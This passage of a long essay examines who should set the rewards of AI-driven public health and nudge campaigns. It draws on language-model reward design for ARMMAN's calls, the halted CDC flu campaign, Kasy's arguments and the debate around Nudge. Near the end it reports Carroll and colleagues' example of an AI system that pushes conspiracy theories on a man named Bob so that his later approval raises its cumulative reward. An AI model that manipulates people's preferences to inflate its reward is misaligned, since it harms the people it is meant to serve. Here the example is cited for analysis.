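R = 0.1s + 2s × (oldest)

where s is 1 if the woman is listening and (oldest) is 1 if she is in the oldest age group. An older woman's listening therefore counts 2.1 and anyone else's counts 0.1, a ratio of 21 to 1. One of DLM's finished rewards was s + 0.2s × (oldest), a ratio of 1.2 to 1. Under DLM's reward, an older woman comes ahead of a younger one only if a call would raise her listening at least five-sixths as much. Under the researchers' reward, one twenty-first as much would be enough. Asking the system to favor older women doesn't settle which of these a health worker wants.

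Vague requests caused plainer errors. The researchers meant a request labeled "Technically Challenged" to favor women who relied on a husband's or family's phone. In one example, DLM's first attempt favored women who were illiterate, used a husband's phone or took calls in the evening. After feedback, it favored women who used a husband's phone and had one of three organizational affiliations, which had nothing to do with what the researchers meant. On average, only about 6% of the facts DLM used for this request were ones the researchers had in mind. More simulation can't fix this, because it only shows who would listen under each reward and can't show what the person meant. Behari and colleagues accept that unclear requests may need more human feedback, and they want health experts to monitor the results for each group.

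### When two requests conflict

A health worker might ask for priority for both low-income women and older women. With a fixed number of calls, helping one group more can mean helping the other less. DLM leaves the language model to decide how to balance them. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that the model did this unpredictably. Sometimes it heavily favored one group, and sometimes it chose a reward when another candidate would have been better for both groups.

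In their alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, the language model still writes the candidates (20 in the tests) but doesn't make the final choice. A separate component scores how well each candidate satisfies each request, and a rule chosen by the user combines the scores. The approach treats requests like voters and comes from social choice theory, which studies how to turn conflicting preferences into one decision.

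Suppose reward A satisfies the request about low-income women at 0.9 and the request about older women at 0.1, while reward B satisfies each at 0.45:

| Rule | Reward A | Reward B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 1.0 | 0.9 | A |
| Product of the scores | 0.09 | 0.2025 | B |
| Lowest score | 0.1 | 0.45 | B |

The sum favors the most satisfaction overall, even if one request gets almost none. The minimum protects whichever request does worst. All three rules belong to one family, which combines scores x and y as

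((x^p + y^p) / 2)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 ranks rewards by their sum, and letting p approach 0 ranks them by their product. As p becomes more negative, the ranking approaches a ranking by their minimum. Reward A ranks first only if p is above about 0.74, so lowering p modestly from 1 would change the decision.

The scale of the scores can also change which reward the system chooses. If the scoring component doubled every score for the request about older women, the sums would become 1.1 for reward A and 1.35 for reward B, so the system would choose reward B. Doubling the scores has the same effect as giving that request a weight of two. Users can set such weights openly, but they could also arise by accident from a quirk in the scoring.

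Verma and colleagues tested the method only in simulations. The more realistic simulation had 2,100 women, 210 calls per round and 12 rounds. It used ARMMAN's records to estimate how women's listening changes without calls, but the researchers invented the effects of the calls because real calls were too rare to estimate those effects well. When the simulator supplied the scores, the method beat DLM on both the combined benefit to the two groups and the benefit to the group that did worse, whichever rule the user chose.

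The tests also showed that a request can affect people it doesn't mention. In one case, DLM's reward for prioritizing low-income women reduced listening among highly educated women. The researchers added an instruction to leave other groups' listening unchanged. With DLM, the instruction turned a 6.8% gain for the priority groups into a slight loss and barely reduced the side effects. With the Social Choice Language Model, it raised the priority groups' gain from 13.1% to 15.4% and cut the measure of side effects by about two-thirds.

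A separate rule therefore balances requests better than a longer prompt does, at least in simulation, but it can't correct a request that the language model has misinterpreted. If the model interprets "technically challenged" as "illiterate", the rule will balance the interests of the wrong group of women.

### Later systems

Some successors try to keep a new request from undoing what a program already does well. Xiong and Tambe (2025), in *VORTEX*, keep the program's original reward and have a language model write a bonus to add to it. They present this as a way to spare officials from choosing weights, but their own mathematics includes one. In effect, the system maximizes

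λU − (1 − λ)C

where U is the original objective and C is the gap between the mix of people served and the mix that the user wants. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. If nobody sets it, the back-and-forth between the language model and its feedback settles the balance instead.

In an example from the paper, coverage rose from 22.0% to 27.5% while the original objective fell from 82.4 to 80.7. The written feedback then recommended a larger bonus for patients under 25 and a smaller one for those over 60, "who are frequently selected but yield no benefit". An official should see advice like this before it takes effect, because it lowers the priority of a whole age group.

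*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) and *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) both concern training language models on people's preferences when some of the recorded preferences are wrong. Better training may help a model write sensible rewards in general, but it is less likely to reveal what a particular health worker meant by a vague phrase.

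The work with the most government involvement is about health facilities rather than messages. Ethiopia's health ministry is upgrading rural health posts to offer services such as childbirth care. In *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026) worked with the ministry and the Ethiopian Public Health Institute to develop a method for choosing which posts to upgrade. An algorithm first picks sites that would bring care within reach of the most people. A language model then shifts upgrades between districts to fit experts' written advice, changing at most two per round.

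The method guarantees at least 1 − e^(−ab) of the best possible coverage. Here, a is the share of sites that must pass a coverage test, and b is how much coverage each of those sites must add, as a fraction of what the best available site would add. The guarantee is 63% when a and b are both 1, and 22% when both are 0.5. These are worst cases, and Trabelsi and colleagues report that coverage stayed high in tests on data from three regions. Even so, whoever sets a and b decides how much coverage the ministry will risk to follow its experts' advice.

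Kong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for Social Impact*, describe a workflow in which the user chooses among a few solutions based on different readings of a request. That could catch the error about technically challenged women, provided that the user can tell what each solution would do. One of their sample rewards shows why this is difficult:

reward = engaged + 3 × (lowest_education or second_lowest_education)

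A formula that adds 3 for low education would change nothing if taken literally, because a woman with little schooling gets the extra 3 whether or not she listens, and no phone call can alter her education. The bonus gives her priority only if it depends on listening, as in engaged × (1 + 3 × low education), which makes her listening count four times as much as another woman's. A health worker could easily approve the wrong formula, since it looks as though it favors women with little schooling. She would have a better chance of spotting the mistake if the system showed her how many women in each group would get a call.

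## Who has the authority to choose the target

A health worker who approves a formula like that decides whose listening counts in the program, although setting priorities may not be part of her job. In a government campaign, a minister or agency head usually has formal authority over the target. But many people work on the target before it is expressed as a number, and most of them can change it.

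### The candidates

Elected officials, and the people they appoint to run departments, have the strongest legal claim to choose the target. They control budgets and can start or stop a campaign, and voters or a legislature can hold them to account. They tend to know the goal much better than the details. A minister who wants poorer pensioners to have more money may not know whether the department's software counts claims or awards. In practice, these officials decide the goal and whether the campaign runs, but little else unless they ask about the details.

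Expert agencies know the evidence, but they get their legal power from the officials above them. In the US, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends which vaccines people should get. CIDRAP's *ACIP postponement, shelving of CDC vaccine campaigns stir fears* explains that the health secretary appoints ACIP's voting members and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, doesn't have to accept their advice. But the CDC has traditionally accepted it, and insurers' coverage depends partly on it. ACIP has therefore largely determined which vaccines American doctors recommend, even though it can't order anyone to follow its advice. Its members answer to the secretary and, less formally, to other scientists.

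A behavioral insights unit has no power to give orders. It answers to the agency that hired it, and it knows what kinds of messages change behavior. It has the most influence when someone has to turn a goal into a measured outcome.

Contractors answer to the agency through a contract, and its written specification can set the target behavior before a campaign exists. In 2025, the US health department sought contractors to make "viral" and "edgy" content urging Americans to exercise, according to KFF Health News' *Under Kennedy, America's Health Department Is in the Business of Promoting Kennedy*. An earlier version of the request also asked for help promoting wearable devices such as step counters, which the health secretary wanted every American to be wearing within four years. Wearing a step counter is a different target behavior from exercising, and a contractor paid to promote step counters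 could succeed without anyone exercising more. The platforms that carry the ads answer mainly to their owners and have less say over the goal, but they supply much of the data. If a platform reports views and clicks, and the agency can't link them to vaccination records, the agency will probably optimize the campaign for views and clicks.

Engineers have no authority to make policy, yet they often choose the reward. For example, they chose the 30-minute window in LowSalt4Life and the penalty of 100 in Oralytics. The engineers may be the only people who know exactly what the system maximizes, and they answer to an employer. The university teams published their reasoning, but a commercial supplier might not.

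Frontline staff know the people a campaign is for. In Jordan, the International Rescue Committee's staff correctly expected cash to do best. Frontline staff also control how they use their contact with those people. A health worker who phones a woman on SAHELI's list can use the call to discuss calcium pills or the messages the woman has stopped hearing. But frontline staff answer to managers and can rarely change the list.

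The people who receive a message know best what prevents them from adopting the behavior, and they decide whether to adopt it. They can ignore the message, complain about it or vote against the government that sent it, but none of this lets them choose the target. Whether they would accept the target if asked is a separate question.

### A behavioral unit and 67 city departments

The best evidence on how a unit and a government share these decisions comes from US cities. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022) followed up 73 randomized trials that 67 city departments ran with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, mostly between 2015 and 2019.

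A city began the process by asking for help. In most cases, over a series of calls, a city employee and one of the team's behavioral scientists agreed on the exact outcome to target. They also discussed how many people the trial could include and whether a small change, such as a reworded letter, might work. The project went ahead only after the team confirmed that the trial could detect an effect. City lawyers and communications staff helped design the messages. DellaVigna and colleagues don't mention any role for the residents who would receive them.

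Cities therefore supplied the goals, and the two sides chose the outcome together. But the conditions for a trial favored some outcomes over others. A letter about unpaid traffic fines meets them more easily than a plan to make fines affordable, because thousands of people get the letter and the city records who pays within three months. The trials most often concerned revenue and debt, registration, or workforce and education. Debt collection could become a common subject of trials without anyone ranking it above the city's other problems.

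Once a trial ended, the city decided whether to adopt the tested message. Cities did so after only 27% of the trials, and the results made surprisingly little difference. They adopted 30% of the messages with a clear positive effect and 25% of those that seemed to have made things worse. Cities were much more likely to adopt a message if they had already been sending that letter or email. They kept the new wording in 14 of 21 such trials, but adopted only 6 of the 52 messages that were entirely new.

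The gap was nearly as large for electronic messages, which cost almost nothing to send, so DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it mainly to inertia. Staff only have to change the wording of a letter that already goes out every year, but someone has to remember to send a new one. Adoption was also more common in cities where the original contact still worked (33% against 17%), although that difference could be due to chance. These cities had volunteered for the work, so adoption may be even lower elsewhere.

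An adaptive campaign shifts to the winning message by itself, so it would automate the step at which most of these results got lost. This is a gain if the target is good. But a city that keeps sending a letter because it sent one last year will probably keep a reward for the same reason, long after the employee who agreed to it on a call has left.

### The end of "Wild to Mild"

A change of leadership can also replace a target within days. In 2023, the CDC launched its "Wild to Mild" flu vaccination campaign, which paired wild animals with cute counterparts, such as a lion with a kitten, to convey that a flu shot can make the illness milder even when it doesn't prevent it. Stone (2025), in *Trump administration yanks CDC flu vaccine campaign*, reports that the agency was responding to falling vaccination rates and aimed especially at pregnant women and children. People ran the campaign, and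 no AI system chose its messages.

The campaign's target behavior was getting vaccinated, but it also tried to change a belief about what the vaccine does. A CDC official called the campaign very successful because people understood the message and were swayed by it. The agency also reported that its ads on public transit had reached more than 30 million riders, but neither that figure nor the official's assessment measured how many people got vaccinated.

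In February 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became head of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC. The next day, a CDC employee wrote in an email that HHS communications director Andrew Nixon had asked the agency to withdraw all ads "related to flu or anything encouraging shots or vaccinations". Health Policy Watch's *RFK Changes Terms for US Vaccine Committee* dates the email to February 14. Nixon confirmed in his own email, "This was a direct ask from Secretary Kennedy."

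On February 19, leaders at the CDC's immunization center told staff that HHS had reviewed the campaign and that it would not continue. A CDC employee told Stone that the paid ads were due to end that day anyway, so the order may have shortened that season's advertising by only a few days. The news outlet Stat then reported that CDC officials had heard that Kennedy wanted future vaccine campaigns to promote "informed consent" instead, the principle that patients should understand a treatment's risks and benefits before agreeing to it.

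HHS disputed parts of this. In the trade article *CDC's 'Wild to Mild' flu vaccine campaign muzzled amid HHS handover*, an HHS spokesperson said the CDC "was not told to take down the flu vaccination campaign webpage" and blamed officials hostile to Kennedy and President Trump. That denial covers the webpage but not the ads. Former employees later told KFF Health News that Nixon had considered an "informed choice" campaign with more emphasis on vaccine risks. Nixon called this "categorically false".

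The emails became public in June 2026. Debra Houry, who had resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer, gave them to Democratic staff on the Senate health committee, and *Emails Revealing Secretary Kennedy's Politicization of CDC* (Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff, 2026) quotes the ones above. The memo is openly partisan, but the emails are strong evidence of who gave the order because the people carrying it out, including Nixon, wrote them at the time. In *What the CDC Emails Show*, the physician Céline Gounder adds that the CDC's communications chief, Kevin Griffis, objected in writing, warning of "significant reputational risk" and likely "legal issues". According to Gounder, Kennedy's aides planned to replace the ads with an "informed consent" campaign, which supports Stat's report.

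Griffis's legal worry aside, Kennedy had ordinary authority over the CDC's advertising because the president had chosen him and the Senate had confirmed him. He used it to stop a campaign for one target and, if the reports are right, to ask for a campaign for another. In the earlier HPV example, the equivalent would be changing the target from getting daughters vaccinated to having parents decide after hearing the risks and benefits.

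Kennedy removed all 17 ACIP members in June 2025. NPR's *Flu shot recommendation for kids dropped just as the illness rages* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the government stopped recommending flu shots for all children. Two months later, a federal judge put the CDC's changes to the vaccine schedule on hold, according to Gounder's *Why a Top CDC Scientist Saved 250 Pages of Her Own Emails*. By June, HHS was asking for a faster appeal, as AMGA (2026), an association of medical groups, told its members. AHCA/NCAL's *CDC Issues Interim Guidance for the 2026-2027 Flu Season* says that the July 2025 recommendations still apply, including routine annual flu vaccination.

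荆 (2026) reported in *流感季提前 美卫生部叫停疫苗宣传引担忧*, a Xinhua article based on CNN's coverage, that the halted ad campaign had not resumed by November 2026 and that a CDC social media account about flu had gone silent. That month the CDC still published *2026 National Influenza Vaccination Week* (2026), a page that encourages everyone aged six months and older to get a flu shot. It also tells readers to review the risks and benefits and decide "whether and/or which specific product is best for you". Someone who does that carefully and declines has followed the second instruction but not the first. A reader could find the page balanced, but an engineer would have to choose between the two instructions to turn it into a reward.

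The effect of the lost advertising on vaccination is uncertain. CIDRAP's *What we don't see about vaccines COULD hurt us* cites a study that linked more advertising in an earlier federal COVID-19 campaign to more self-reported first doses. The study makes some effect plausible, but it can't show how many people got flu shots because of "Wild to Mild."

### If a system had been running the campaign

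Suppose the CDC had been running an adaptive campaign with vaccinations as its reward when Kennedy's order arrived. The agency could easily have stopped the campaign, but making it stress informed consent would have been harder, because the agency could have formally complied with the order without achieving that change in practice.

Staff might add a message that gives equal space to risks and benefits without changing the reward. If 12% of people got vaccinated after the old message and 10% after the new one, a system using Thompson sampling would learn to favor the old one, and the new message's share would shrink toward zero. With two messages and the kind of minimum share that the Jordan trial used, it would level off at 10%. Most people would then still get the old message, even though no employee had disobeyed the secretary's new policy.

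The alternative is to change the reward, which requires a way to measure informed decisions. The agency could send people a short quiz about the vaccine and reward the system for correct answers, whether or not people got vaccinated. It would have to discard what the system had learned from optimizing for vaccinations, or the campaign would start out favoring the messages that did best under the old target. A hurried team might instead reward visits to a page about side effects because they are easy to count. The system would then come to favor wording that worried people enough to click.

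The 2025 order also had to pass through several people. Nixon phoned a CDC employee, the employee wrote it down, and Griffis objected. The public noticed because the ads disappeared. With a learning system, one person with access to the settings could change the reward, and the system could still send every approved message, but in different proportions. An engineer who disliked the new policy could just as quietly leave the old reward in place. In either case, legal authority over the target has little practical effect unless the official who holds it can see the settings and someone records each change.

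### Kasy's case for sharing the choice

Maximilian Kasy, one of the economists who devised exploration sampling, thinks that conflicts over objectives are the central problem with AI. He sets out his argument in *The Political Economy of AI* (2024) and develops it in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026). It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems maximize a measurable objective.
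2. People's objectives conflict, so almost any choice of objective creates winners and losers.
3. Those who control the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI needs control its objective.
4. The people affected should therefore share in choosing it.

The first premise is partly a definition, since Kasy uses "AI" to mean systems that maximize a reward. A bandit algorithm fits this definition well. It works the same way whether its reward counts vaccinations, clicks or quiz answers, and Kasy wants public debate to focus on the choice of reward.

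Authority is more divided in campaigns that use language models. Kasy describes such models as trained partly to predict the next word and partly to produce answers that human raters like. If an agency told one to write flu messages, the developer's training, the agency's instructions and the campaign's reward would all shape what people read, and different parties would have set them. Limits such as SAHELI's rule against selecting a woman twice also affect the outcome, and someone with authority over only the reward would have no say over that rule.

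The flu case supports Kasy on the second premise. He argues that AI applications usually cause controversy because people dispute the objective, and only rarely because the system fails to achieve it. Measuring vaccinations better would not have reconciled Kennedy with the CDC's scientists. In Jordan, however, the refugees, the nonprofit and the researchers all wanted more people in work, and the trouble came from measuring employment at six weeks. Similarly, no one wants Indian mothers to listen to messages that don't help them. Many bad targets in public campaigns are mistakes that everyone involved would be glad to fix, and Kasy gives these too little weight. His argument is stronger when there aren't enough calls or money for everyone, because some people then have to lose out and someone has to set the welfare weights.

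The third premise fits public campaigns least well. Kasy is thinking mostly of the largest AI models, and he notes that OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion, much of it spent on computing. But choosing among six phone calls for farmers in Odisha took hardly any computing power. Kennedy could end the flu campaign without controlling any computing power, because he had legal authority over the people who ran it.

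Whoever holds the data limits which targets are practical, even if somebody else makes the final choice. Phone records made listening a convenient reward for ARMMAN, and access to vaccination records changed which main outcome the Chinese HPV trial measured. An agency that rents a language model is similarly limited by what the developer lets the model write.

People who receive a government letter about a fine did not buy it and can't switch to another government, whereas customers who dislike a company's product can buy something else. Consumer choice is therefore a weak argument against democratic control of government campaigns. Withholding their own data wouldn't help recipients much either, since a system can learn how to treat them from data about similar people. Kasy concludes that individual privacy rights can't deal with such collective harms.

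His conclusion still depends on the moral premise that people are owed a say over power used on them. Most people would probably accept that premise but disagree about what it requires. For a flu vaccine, "those affected" includes the person who gets the shot, a newborn next door and anyone waiting for a hospital bed. Nearly all the adults among them can already vote, and an elected president chose Kennedy.

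Kasy calls for public debate and "binding collective decision-making" at many levels of society, not just through elections. A city could ask a panel of residents drawn by lot whether its letters about fines should encourage full payment or enrollment in a payment plan. The residents could answer without understanding the algorithm. They would find it harder to choose a value of γ, or to say how fast a dollar loses value as a household gets richer, without a lot of help from experts who might steer them.

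They would have the same claim over an ordinary letter, so the argument isn't really specific to AI. But an official who has doubts about a letter can soften it or not send it, while an optimizing system keeps optimizing for the same reward until someone changes it.

### Elected officials, experts or both

The case for democratic choice is strongest when the dispute is about values. A flu campaign spends public money to persuade healthy people to have an injection. Training in epidemiology can't settle how hard a government should press them, and voters can't remove a panel of scientists whose answer they dislike. Kennedy's defenders could also point to the department's earlier campaign, "Risk Less. Do More.", which HHS described as an effort to increase "awareness of, confidence in, and uptake of vaccines" among people at risk. That objective doesn't allow for people who understand the facts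 and still decline. Elected senators questioned Kennedy in April 2026. *CDC nominee says she won't betray science* (Stobbe, 2026) reports that in July they pressed Erica Schwartz, the nominee to lead the CDC, on whether she would protect the agency from political meddling.

Experts have the better claim to authority on questions of fact. Whether a flu shot reduces hospital admissions doesn't depend on who won an election, and a campaign built on a false belief fails people regardless of their values. In November 2025, the CDC changed a webpage to falsely assert that vaccines may cause autism. Houry says that in about six months as the agency's top doctor under Kennedy, she met him once, for about a minute, and never got to brief him.

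Independence also keeps a tool of persuasion away from people who might use it for their own benefit. KFF Health News found Kennedy in 77 of the 101 posts it counted on the health department's Instagram account from January to August 2025. His predecessor had appeared in about a fifth of the posts the year before. A system that learns what persuades each person could do far more for the official who controls it than an Instagram account can. This risk seems a stronger reason for independence than superior knowledge, because politicians can always ask experts for advice.

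Authority can also be divided by question. Elected officials would choose a campaign's goal, such as vaccinations or informed decisions. Experts whom those officials couldn't dismiss for their findings would check the factual claims and judge whether the reward tracks the target. Neither group could change the reward alone. US vaccine policy already divided authority this way to a small extent. A panel voted publicly on changes to the recommendations, and opponents could challenge the procedure in court, where a judge paused the changes. The advertising seems to have had no comparable protection, and a phone call was enough to stop it.

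Such a division is only as strong as the rules on appointment and dismissal. Kennedy replaced the whole vaccine panel. In August 2025, his chief of staff wrote to CDC director Susan Monarez about "the absolute need for political review of major decisions at CDC". Kennedy fired her eight days later.

Division is worse when rival bodies each run their own campaign. Healthbeat's *Anti-vaccine polices may be slowing, but the damage could be lasting* (2026) describes states joining regional groups that review the evidence and publish their own vaccine recommendations. Medical societies have taken the CDC's place in urging people to get flu shots, according to Scientific American's *Top medical leaders urge Americans to get their flu and COVID shots*. Vaccine makers, which profit from each dose, have done the same, according to Becker's *With flu season in full swing* (2026). These efforts probably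 reach people who would otherwise hear nothing. But Anne Zink, an emergency physician and formerly Alaska's chief medical officer, told KFF Health News that her patients increasingly say they don't know what to trust.

Learning systems could make that confusion worse. One person might get texts from a state system rewarded for vaccinations, a federal system rewarded for informed decisions and a pharmacy system rewarded for sales. Each system would adjust to her responses, and nobody would be responsible for their combined effect on her.

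Dividing up a campaign's decisions and naming an official for each avoids most of these problems. It would not have saved "Wild to Mild", because an elected government could still have preferred the other target. But it would have required Kennedy's department to announce the change and explain how it would judge whether people were making informed decisions.

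## Whether the people targeted would accept the target

An official can have the authority to choose a target that many recipients would reject. The best-known standard for such cases comes from *Nudge*, a 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They argued for steering people's choices through means such as reminders, warnings and defaults, without removing options or significantly changing financial incentives. They wrote that the aim should be to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

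### From the standard to a limit on targets

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which suggests a route to a destination the driver has picked. If a campaign should work like that, the standard limits which behaviors it may target:

1. The campaign's purpose is to make the people it targets better off.
2. Those people's own judgments decide whether they are better off.
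3. Some of them would judge that the target behavior leaves them worse off.
4. The campaign therefore should not steer those people toward it.

The first premise is true of only some campaigns. Sunstein (2016), in *As Judged by Themselves*, applies the standard to choices that put only the chooser at risk, and points out that many nudges exist to reduce harm to others. The second premise is stronger than his own view that welfare is what matters and people's judgments are a good but imperfect test of it. The third premise does not specify when people judge or in what state of mind. A parent might resent a vaccination reminder at first and be grateful for it a year later.

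The limit applies to the behavior a campaign promotes, regardless of how it promotes it. Even an honest, gentle letter can promote something its reader has good reason not to do.

### Four targets

Benefit reminders meet the standard most easily. *Applying behavioural insights responsibly* describes how BETA, the Australian government's behavioral insights unit, tested texts reminding job seekers to report their income. More people reported on time, and people on income support generally don't want to lose it by forgetting a form. Most pensioners who are eligible for Pension Credit but not receiving it would presumably also be glad of the money. A few may have decided not to claim. One letter would hardly bother them, but a system rewarded for claims has no incentive to send only one.

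A flu shot protects the person who gets it and, to some extent, the people around them. If a healthy 25-year-old man understands his own risk and would rather not get the shot, the standard gives a health department no reason to keep pressing him for his own sake. The department can still ask him to get vaccinated to protect a newborn next door, but it then has to defend the target by how much his shot protects others. His case would be different if he declined because he thought the vaccine causes flu. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, argues that when a false belief drives a choice, a planner can sensibly ask what the person would want without that belief.

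Most drivers would rather not pay their fines, and the state doesn't need them to feel better off for paying. BETA justifies campaigns against speeding and tax avoidance by their benefit to society, and judges whether they are appropriate by existing law and social norms. Whether drivers would accept the target still matters for part of a campaign to collect fines. Once a driver owes the money, she probably wants to know the deadline, as did the people in New South Wales who kept their licenses. But her duty to pay doesn't determine how hard an agency should press her if she can't afford the fine or is disputing it.

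Organ donation is the hardest of the four. The benefit goes entirely to others. Much of the case for getting people to pay fines also rests on benefits to others, but people aren't legally required to donate their organs. Matthew Davies, an adviser in New Zealand's justice sector, said that donation and seat belts both save lives, but that donation calls for ethical limits that seat belts don't. His comments appear in ANZSOG's *Nudge, sludge, and test before you judge* (2025), an account of a discussion among practitioners. A reminder to register suits someone who has long meant to donate. If someone has never thought about it, a default of donating would give her a preference under the claim of respecting one she already had, and nobody can ask her after the donation whether she approves. An agency that wants a target most people could accept might ask everyone to record a decision, whichever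 way they decide, though this would probably produce fewer donors than asking people to register.

### Whether planners can know what people want

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that planners can apply the standard even when only the chooser's welfare is at stake. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), he argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of the standard.

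On one reading, people's judgments are the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. To identify those choices, a planner has to remove the errors from what people actually choose, and Sugden sees no independent test of what counts as an error. *Nudge* describes a cafeteria where customers' choices depend on how the manager arranges the food. If the arrangement would also sway people who were making no mistakes, removing mistakes doesn't uncover a fixed preference for fruit or cake. Sugden thinks Thaler and Sunstein reason backward about obesity, taking it as obvious that obesity is bad for people and inferring that obese people must be choosing in error.

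The other reading counts only preferences that people acknowledge even while acting against them. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashews that his dinner guests were eating too fast, and they thanked him. Sugden accepts that the guests wanted to be nudged, but he thinks such cases are much rarer than *Nudge* implies. He imagines a questionnaire for Jane, an overweight woman who knows what dieticians advise and usually picks the cake. She might say that she can't resist it. Or she might say that living to a great age doesn't appeal to her, that her grandparents were fat and lived long, or that experts keep changing their advice. A dietician could think these last three reasons are poor, but Jane wouldn't be admitting to a mistake by giving them.

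Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) replies that the question covered any problem, however small, in any part of life, and began by telling people that many others believe they have one. He would rather count how many people restrain themselves when they can. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, people were using a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. That is about 0.1% of users a week, and could approach 6% over a year if each was a different person. Neither the survey nor the betting data shows how many people want a government's help with their diet.

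Sunstein concedes part of the objection. He thinks many people have clear wishes in advance, as does Luke, his example of a man with heart disease who forgets his pills and is glad of his doctor's texts. But he also describes Thomas, who can't decide whether to have an operation. Thomas has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, refuses it if the doctor stresses what he could lose by going ahead, and is equally content either way. The doctor therefore can't use Thomas's approval to decide what to recommend, so Sunstein would look directly at Thomas's welfare or at what informed people tend to choose. Sugden doubts that the contentment would last, because Thomas might read a website with the opposite emphasis on his way to the operating theater and wish he had chosen differently.

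Hausman accepts Sugden's criticism and drops the standard. He thinks planners can rely on rules of thumb about what is good for most people, such as that fruit is a healthier dessert than chocolate mousse and that better health is usually worth having. Some people will be exceptions, but a nudge does them little harm because they can easily ignore it. This is a sensible defense of putting the fruit at the front, but a much weaker one of software that tries different messages until it finds one that a particular person doesn't ignore.

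Learning from responses doesn't give the software what Sugden says planners lack either. If Luke takes his pill after a text and Jane gives in and buys the fruit, the system records a success for each. Jane's objection would affect what the system learns only if somebody asked her about it and included her answer in the reward.

### Targeting an action or a decision

An agency that can't tell Luke from Jane could try to help both decide well and leave the choice to them. In *Boosting*, Herzog and Hertwig (2024) call this a "boost", an intervention that improves people's competence to make choices that fit their own goals. Unlike a nudge, which targets a behavior, a boost targets a skill or understanding that people can choose whether to use.

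One of their examples concerns sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have it, 80% of those with it have certain symptoms, and 10% of those without it have the same symptoms. Many people would badly overestimate the chance that a patient with the symptoms has sepsis. The boost teaches them to picture 100 patients. Ten have sepsis, and eight of those have the symptoms. Ninety don't have it, and nine of those have the symptoms. So 8 of the 17 patients with symptoms have sepsis, or 47%.

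A system could use correct answers as its reward, as in the flu vaccine quiz. But boosts work only for people with the ability and motivation to learn, and Herzog and Hertwig warn that boosts can leave individuals responsible for problems that need regulation. A campaign that boosted only the people who learn fastest could also widen the gap between them and everyone else.

*Nudge plus* (Banerjee and John, 2024) proposes a compromise that pairs a nudge with a prompt to reflect. Herzog and Hertwig describe an experiment in which people using a hypothetical food delivery service were asked whether they would pledge to eat more sustainably, and then got the greenest meal as their default. Of the methods compared, this had the largest effect on what people intended to order. The target was still the greener meal, though. An adaptive campaign rewarded for green orders would keep the prompt to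 reflect only as long as it increased those orders.

Better understanding can also reduce uptake. *The ethics of boost* (Bovens, 2025) discusses a graphic about breast cancer screening. Among 200 women, screening prevents one death from breast cancer, but three women are treated for a cancer that would never have threatened their lives. Across the UK's program, that is about 1,300 lives saved and 4,000 needless treatments a year. The National Health Service gives these figures in words in its leaflet but declined to publish the graphic. The graphic also makes clear that, of the 12 women who survive after screening finds their cancer, 11 would have survived without screening. Bovens suspects that the service feared putting women off, and thinks it may be right to "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

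Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *A reply to Luc Bovens*, object that the graphic also leaves out false alarms and the distress they cause. They don't think planners should make this trade-off for women whose preferences differ. By the standard in *Nudge*, their argument is stronger. A woman who would decline screening if she understood the figures has not accepted the target, and since breast cancer isn't contagious, the health service can't justify the target as a way to protect others. Bovens is right that lower uptake would lead to more deaths. If 1% fewer women were screened, and they were typical of the rest, about 13 more would die each year.

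### When the campaign changes the answer

Thomas had no settled preference, so his doctor had none to override. A campaign can also replace a preference that someone already has, and its organizers can then cite her approval as evidence that the change was right.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how a system could come to do this. In their example, an AI system can leave Bob alone or expose him to conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. As he is now, Bob rates the first exposure at −100. Once he believes, he rates each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them gets

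−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

over three rounds, which beats leaving him alone. The system doesn't need any interest in conspiracies to choose this. It gets there because it counts Bob's later ratings without asking how he came to hold them.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the influence was bad. A smoker who hates the first antismoking message but is glad of every later one after quitting could give the same ratings. An agency therefore has to decide whether to rely on a person's judgment from before the influence or after it.

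Following *earlier preferences* would protect Bob, who didn't want to become a believer. But it would also have kept the smoker from getting the messages he came to value. And if Bob had been a believer at the start, a system that followed his earlier preferences would keep showing him conspiracy theories and try to draw him back if he lost interest.

Judging a target by people's *later preferences* takes account of what they have learned, but it also justifies any influence that succeeds in changing those preferences. If only Bob's final view counts, even a single exposure is justified if it brings him to accept the target.

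*Reflective preferences* are what someone would want with good information and no bias. They seem the fairest basis, but somebody has to decide what counts as bias. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a nudge to raise a pension contribution from £140 to £200 a month. A worker might refuse because she cares much less about her life at 70 than about her life now. Some theorists would call that irrational and correct for it, and others would not. Whether the nudge matches her reflective preferences depends on which theory the planner holds, so Sugden's objection applies here too.

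Asking people both before and after seems an obvious repair, but Pettigrew finds a case that defeats it. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, he will value parenthood at only 12 and the child-free life at 8. He prefers adopting at both times, yet it makes his life much worse by his own later estimate. Pettigrew's answer is to average the values of a person's present and future selves. With three-quarters of the weight on the present self, adopting scores

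¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

and staying child-free scores 120, so a government shouldn't nudge him to adopt.

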